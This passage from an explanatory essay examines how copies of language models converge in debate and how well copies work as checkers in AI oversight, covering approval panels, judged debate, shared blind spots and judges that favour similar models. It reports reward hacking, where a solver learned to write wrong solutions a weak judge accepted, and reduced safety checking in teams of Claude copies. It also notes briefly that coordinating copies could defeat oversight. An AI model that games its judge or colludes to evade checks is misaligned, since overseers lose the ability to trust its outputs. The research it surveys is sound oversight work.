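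Yao and colleagues also controlled the behaviour with prompts at eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts agreement first. Across the combinations they tried, accuracy for two copies of Qwen ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% and was lowest when both were peacemakers, so making the copies more agreeable lowered accuracy by less than two points. The best panels often mixed the two personalities; a copy that never changes its answer can't benefit when another copy is right.

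Prompting a model to be agreeable doesn't show how much its training contributes to conformity. To measure that, researchers would need to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, or show a copy the same answer labelled once as a user's message and once as a program's output. Without such tests, sycophancy remains a plausible but unestablished cause of the conformity that others have measured.

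### Information cascades

Groups can also converge on a wrong answer even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody is trying to please anyone. Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it using the example of people who decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

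Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol must each judge whether a claim is true. Before they see any evidence, the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each person then gets private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

1. Ann's evidence points to "true", so she answers "true".
2. Bob can infer what Ann's evidence was. If his own agrees, he answers "true". If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he answers "true".
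3. Carol's evidence points to "false". But Ann's pointed to "true", and Bob's probably did as well. Taking everything into account, the claim is still about 57% likely to be true, so Carol answers "true".

Carol would have given the same answer whatever her evidence, so her answer tells the next person nothing. That person is in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone afterwards. If p is the probability that one person's evidence is right, the probability that a cascade settles on the right answer is

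P(right) = p(p+1) / ( 2(1 − p + p²) )

With p at 70%, a cascade is right about 75% of the time, however many people join it. A large group that shared its evidence instead of only its answers would be right almost every time. A cascade is also fragile. Everyone in it relies on little more than the first two decisions, so one new piece of public evidence can end it.

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for language-model agents that act in sequence and combine evidence by the rules of probability. After a finite number of steps, the agents ignore their private observations and all take the same action.

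Information cascades should be less likely in multi-agent debate, because all the copies answer before seeing each other's answers and then share their reasons as well. Copies with the same prompt also have no private evidence to ignore. Cascade theory applies better to a chain of copies where each has a different document and sees only the verdicts of earlier copies, not their reasons.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested a chain of this sort with 13 models. The copies had different invented musical tastes. Each copy in turn chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, copies could see how many earlier copies had recommended each song. For each model, the researchers repeated these runs in eight separate populations of 720 copies.

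When the counts were visible, different songs became popular in different populations. For all 13 models, when the songs were also listed in order of popularity, the first 30 copies' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to copies that saw no counts did. On average, popularity moved about four times as far from that independent appeal as it did in a well-known experiment with people. In the human experiment, later choices moved back towards independent preferences in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices did not consistently do so.

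More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when songs appeared in order of popularity. The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to and downloaded songs, while the models read lyrics. Musical taste has no correct answer, so the experiment shows how early choices can decide a group's outcome but not how often that outcome is wrong.

### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

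In a cascade, chance decides which answer wins. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied how debate can turn a small bias that all the copies share into near-unanimity. Her theory uses the physicists' models of magnets that Balasubramanian and colleagues applied to judges. For a choice between two options, it reduces to

m(t+1) = tanh( ( λ z m(t) + h ) / T )

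Here m is the panel's average answer, which is −1 if every copy picks one option and +1 if every copy picks the other. The conformity parameter λ sets how strongly a copy responds to each answer it reads, z is the number of answers it reads, h is the model's own lean toward one option, and T is the sampling temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

At a temperature of 1, a copy with a slight lean (h = 0.05) picks the favoured option 52.5% of the time on its own. If λz is 0.5, repeated exchanges raise this to only 55%. If λz is 2, each exchange amplifies the lean left by the previous one, and after six exchanges 98% of answers are the favoured option. In a very large group, behaviour changes abruptly when λz/T passes 1, a phase transition like water freezing. In a panel of three to ten copies, chance variation makes the change gradual.

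Okawa tested this on tasks without a correct answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I or assigning jobs to Jane and John. Low temperatures and strong initial leans led to near-unanimous panels, as predicted. In a more realistic test, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios. At temperatures below about 0.5, they quickly settled on portfolios dominated by American companies, and their returns were worse. Mixing different models in one panel or giving copies different temperatures weakened the final agreement.

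However, a low temperature can make copies agree even if they don't influence each other. With λ set to zero and a temperature of 0.02, the formula predicts that each copy will pick the favoured option 99% of the time. The investment panels did become more biased from round to round, so reading each other's answers, or simply answering again, had some effect. A reflection control, in which each copy reconsiders its answer without seeing the others, would distinguish between these two explanations.

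Okawa fitted the formula to debates and found negative values of λ for the GPT models, which would mean that they tended to move away from the others' answers. Yet panels of GPT-4.1 Nano provide some of her main examples of biased consensus, so for these models at least, something other than conformity must have contributed to the consensus.

### What is left of the panel's independence

Whatever causes the copies to converge, their agreement removes dissent that might have prompted someone to check the answer. Batra and colleagues looked at panels that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous. In 73% to 83% of them, the final answer was the one that two copies had given at the start, so debate left the verdict unchanged.

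After three rounds of debate, all the copies gave the same wrong answer more often than in the reflection control, by 3.1 points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama. Debate was only about one point more accurate than the initial vote on Qwen and Gemma, and its gain on Llama could have been chance. Some increase in unanimous wrong answers is unavoidable when more panels end unanimous, and unanimous right answers become more common too. But unanimity after debate no longer shows that every copy reached the answer separately.

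After twelve rounds of debate on questions they had initially disagreed about, three copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three copies that had reconsidered alone. The formula for effective votes gives a value near 1 almost automatically when nearly every panel is unanimous, so the value would be just as low if the copies had pooled their knowledge perfectly and agreed for good reasons. The low value still shows that the second and third matching answers should no longer count as further confirmation.

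The experiment used three models with at most about ten billion weights each, one set of questions in English and one debate procedure. Larger models may keep more of their independence, or lose it faster. Batra and colleagues don't claim that the effects would be the same size in other models or tasks.

### Whether "conformity" is a safer word than "consensus"

Critics who object to calling matching answers a "consensus" often explain the match with other human terms, such as "conformity", "peer pressure" or "groupthink". In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, which research on conformity in language models often cites, people gave visibly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing others do so. "Peer pressure" suggests a fear of disapproval, and "groupthink" suggests a close-knit group whose members suppress their doubts. The copies in the debate experiments had no reputations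 to protect or friendships to lose, and the program passed only text between them.

One defence is that researchers now define conformity by what a copy does, without mentioning motives. Hao and colleagues write that their labels "describe observable response patterns". But the definitions differ:

| Study | What "conformity" measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | A copy that kept its answer alone switches to another copy's bare answer | Whether it might have changed on a second private attempt |
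| Choi and colleagues | A copy switches to the answer of another that disagreed with it | Whether it would have changed anyway, or found the argument convincing |
| Okawa | A number fitted to how a panel's average answer moves between rounds | Why the copies respond to each other |

The definition of conformity can change the result considerably. In the GPT-4o experiment, copies switched to another copy's bare answer in 41% of all cases, which is roughly the conformity rate that a measure without a private control would give. The stricter definition gives a rate of 29% of stable cases, or 18% of all cases.

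An exact definition lets other researchers check a claim, but readers may still take the word to mean more. That is the objection to "consensus", even when it is defined exactly, for example as matching final answers. McDermott's test of replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless one applies equally to the critics' word "conformity". If conformity were renamed G0038, the finding that copies gave up 29% of their stable answers would still hold, but the name would no longer suggest weakness.

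Calling agreement "consensus" makes people more likely to trust an answer too much, while calling it "conformity" makes them more likely to assume that a switch was a failure. Of the 960 switches that Hao and colleagues classified as conformity, 349 corrected an error and 295 introduced one. Assuming that switches are failures can lead to poor design. When Hao and colleagues picked out the copies most likely to switch and prompted them to judge independently, the copies made fewer harmful switches but also fewer helpful ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

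## Copies as checkers in the oversight of AI

AI systems produce more code, text and advice than people have time to check, so developers have language models do much of the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, note that models already do jobs such as grading benchmarks, filtering training data, supplying rewards during training and monitoring systems in use. Copies of a model are the easiest checkers to add, but how much they help depends on what the developer asks them to do.

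### Two ways to use copies

In an approval panel, several copies examine an output separately, and a program releases it only if they all approve. A developer who counts three approvals as three checks assumes that the copies miss different faults.

Copies can also take opposite sides in judged debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. The debaters' opinions aren't counted as votes, so their errors don't have to be independent.

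| | Approval panel | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|
| Task of each copy | Look for faults, then approve or object | Argue for one side |
| What settles the matter | All copies approve | The judge's verdict |
| What the method relies on | Copies that miss different faults | Debaters who gain by exposing each other's faults, and a judge who can recognise a sound objection |
| Where shared weights do harm | A fault that one copy misses, the others tend to miss | Neither side can raise a fault that the model cannot find |

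Suppose a copy has answered that the road needs 10 lamps when it needs 11. If the model tends to forget the last lamp, three more copies may well approve the answer. A copy told to attack the answer might list the lamps' positions and find the eleventh. But if the model has never learned to count both ends, that copy will probably miss it too.

### How much a second or third copy catches

Suppose each of the three checkers in an approval panel misses 10% of faults. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same fault 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

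Now suppose that 8% of all faults are invisible to every copy, because of something the model learned wrongly or never learned. The other 2% that a copy misses are random slips. If s is the share of invisible faults and q is the chance that a copy overlooks a fault it is able to see, then

P(all n copies miss) = s + (1 − s) qⁿ

Here s is 0.08 and q is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. About 8% of faults therefore get past all three copies, 80 times as many as would get past three independent checkers. The table shows how many of 10,000 faults get past every checker. A single checker misses 1,000 in each column.

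| Checkers | Independent errors | 1% of faults invisible to every copy | 8% of faults invisible to every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 182 | 804 |
| 3 | 10 | 107 | 800 |

Even a 1% blind spot lets through more than ten times as many faults as would get through if the copies' errors were independent. A developer can't tell from one checker's record which column applies, and has to give several copies the same known faults and count how many they all miss. The copies must also work separately, since runs that read each other's verdicts tend to converge. These figures are for honest errors, and copies that deliberately coordinated could defeat either an approval panel or a debate.

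### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. Supporters argued that this would also make testing cheaper, because testers could accept any output on which the programs agreed without working out the correct output themselves.

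*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

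Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such tests, given each program's failure rate. Eight programs failed on two of the tests.

A second program still helped, because the average program failed on about 702 tests while the average pair failed together on about 13. Comparing two programs would therefore have exposed most failures. If the programs had failed independently, though, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than 0.4 tests.

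Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the faults peculiar to one program but leave the common ones.

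When one copy checks another's work, the copy that wrote it may have already corrected the mistakes it could detect. A larger share of the remaining mistakes would then be ones that the model can't detect, so the checker's miss rate on mistakes from other sources may underestimate how often it misses these.

Knight and Leveson studied one small problem and concluded that engineers should use N-version programming with care. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently where software must almost never fail. The question is current again because language models have made extra versions cheap, and people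 have started experimenting with many versions written from one specification, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

### Judges that share the author's mistakes

A language model that checks a similar model may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer itself.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to more than 8,700 exam questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers also used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model it marked. Their measure of similarity is how much two models' answers overlap beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce.

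Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. More accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges, which could explain part of this, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

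Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes may be enough to explain it, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge will pass any mistake it shares, whether or not it prefers similar models. The result for an approval panel is the same under either explanation, and copies are the extreme case of similarity.

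Replacing copies with other models may also help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Kim and colleagues' findings on two leaderboards agree with this. The finding is a correlation. To show cause, Goel and colleagues would have needed to make a model less similar to others without changing its abilities, which they acknowledge they could not do.

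### Accuracy and independence in a pair of checkers

Gorbett and colleagues tested how much a second model from a different family reduces shared errors. They used 15 open models from five families and gave pairs of them the same true and false claims. What they call false agreement is the case in which both models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

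P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂) )

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. The main comparison used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

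The formula shows why the benefit is small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims.

| Each model accepts | Error correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Lowering each model's error rate by five points helps more here than lowering the correlation by 0.10. A developer who chooses a less accurate checker because it comes from another company could end up with more shared errors.

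This doesn't mean that a copy is as good as a different model, because even Gorbett and colleagues' pairs within a family consisted of different models. Two copies read by the same probe would give identical verdicts, so in the example both would accept the full 20%. Copies that write their answers with random sampling would do somewhat better, depending on how many of their errors are slips.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. A program gives both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. For written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors. It can't expose a checker that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the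 true one, which is probably what copies would do if they shared a firm misconception.

### Teams of copies that check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a copy often checks less carefully in a group than it does alone, which the arithmetic so far doesn't take into account. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test set would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

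In some runs, one copy did the whole job, and in others, a team of nine did it, with one copy managing and eight writing separate parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single copy's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

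To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any copy had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all of these less often than a single copy. Across the models, single copies scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the gap shrank to four points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. They call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, after studies of bystanders in emergencies. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

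Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one copy responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

A shared blind spot can't explain these results, because the same model did better alone. Missed faults don't account for the whole gap either, because the two goals conflicted and a team could score lower on safety by giving more weight to cost. But the transcripts suggest that many teams never ran the test that would have revealed the problem, and approval from nine copies is worth little if none of them has looked at the finished product.

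### What opposed copies can and cannot add

Judged debate gives one copy a reason to look for errors in the other's argument. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They recommend using the same weights for both debaters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute.

Their own experiment was a simple game. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels and had to state their claims in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The same search method chose the moves for both players, so the improvement came from their opposed goals. But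 both players could see the whole image, and the experimenters had assigned one of them the true digit, so the players could not share a misconception.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, examines what debaters can add when they know the same things. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a mathematical space, and the quality that the judge rewards as one further direction. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and η the amount of the rewarded direction that only the other model's knowledge covers. The gain from debate is then

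Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

If K is 0.8, an η of 0.6 produces a gain of 0.2, while an η of 0.1 produces a gain of 0.006. If the two models have the same knowledge, η is zero and so is the gain. Young therefore calls debate between models with identical weights the "degenerate case".

Young's theorem assumes, among other things, that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge scores every answer correctly. Such a judge never accepts a faulty answer, so a critic has nothing to correct, and debate can help only by adding new knowledge. But Irving and colleagues designed debate for judges who can't assess an answer unaided. The theorem gives good reason to expect that copies won't reach answers beyond their model's knowledge, but it doesn't establish whether one copy can stop a weak judge from accepting another's mistake.

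Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking. The debate version added a critic that used the same weights as the solver. If a share r of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic 1 − r.

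| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is modest. More importantly, as training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. A developer without an answer key needs this stability because they can't tell when to stop training. The result also shows that copies on opposite sides can be useful when the judge is fallible.

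The opposed incentives also caused a problem. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping critiques at 150 words, but the cap also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. They ran the judge eight times on each debate and averaged the votes. This reduced random variation, but a preference for long critiques would affect all eight runs.

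### Whether the judge can use the arguments

Earlier experiments, as summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), had produced mixed results. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not see a text that the debaters could quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested weak judges on a wider range of tasks and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the gains over consultancy were small or absent.

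Elasky and colleagues investigated what causes the difference. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They list only one stronger model for each pairing, so the critic was apparently a copy of the solver. The last column shows the change, relative to consultancy, in a score that weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong answers equally.

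| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems solver gets right alone | Problems judge gets right alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

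Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without testing it. The last pairing gained nothing even though the gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge was wider than in the first. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

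Where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic could also agree with the solver, so the gain came mostly from checking the answer a second time and much less from a contest between two sides.

People may make better use of a debate than some models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true and false statements about little-known technologies. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy produced no improvement. The gain is encouraging, but random guessing would have been right half the time, and the experiment deliberately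 included many people who began with a mistaken belief.

The title overgeneralizes about models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both had much less room to improve than the human judges. But most AI judges gained little across the settings that Carro and colleagues tried.

They also tried panels of judges, which brings back the problem of how to count copies. A weighted vote raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain, even on larger panels. When the judges were copies of one model and discussed the case, those in the minority gave way more often if they were right than if they were wrong. On mixed panels, they gave way more often if they were wrong.

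In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges with more general ability were better at picking the truthful side. Having models argue against each other may not always be the best way to inform a judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

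### Where copies are worth using

Copies are cheap to add because a developer needs no second model or new contract with another company. They also catch random errors. If one copy misses 1,000 of 10,000 faults, and 100 of those are invisible to every copy while the rest are missed at random, a second copy cuts the number missed to about 182.

A new copy also has the advantage of a fresh context. A copy tends to repeat an answer it has already written, but a new one can be given only the answer, with instructions to look for mistakes. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this can work even when the critic and solver share weights. They didn't test an equally able critic from another model family, so it is unknown how much sharing weights weakens a critic.

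Further copies soon add little, and a mediocre check of another kind can then help more. Three copies of the model with the 8% blind spot would together miss 8% of faults. Two of them could be replaced with one outside check, such as running the program on real data. If that check missed 30% of faults, three times as many as a single copy, but its misses were unrelated to the model's, it and the remaining copy would together miss 3%.
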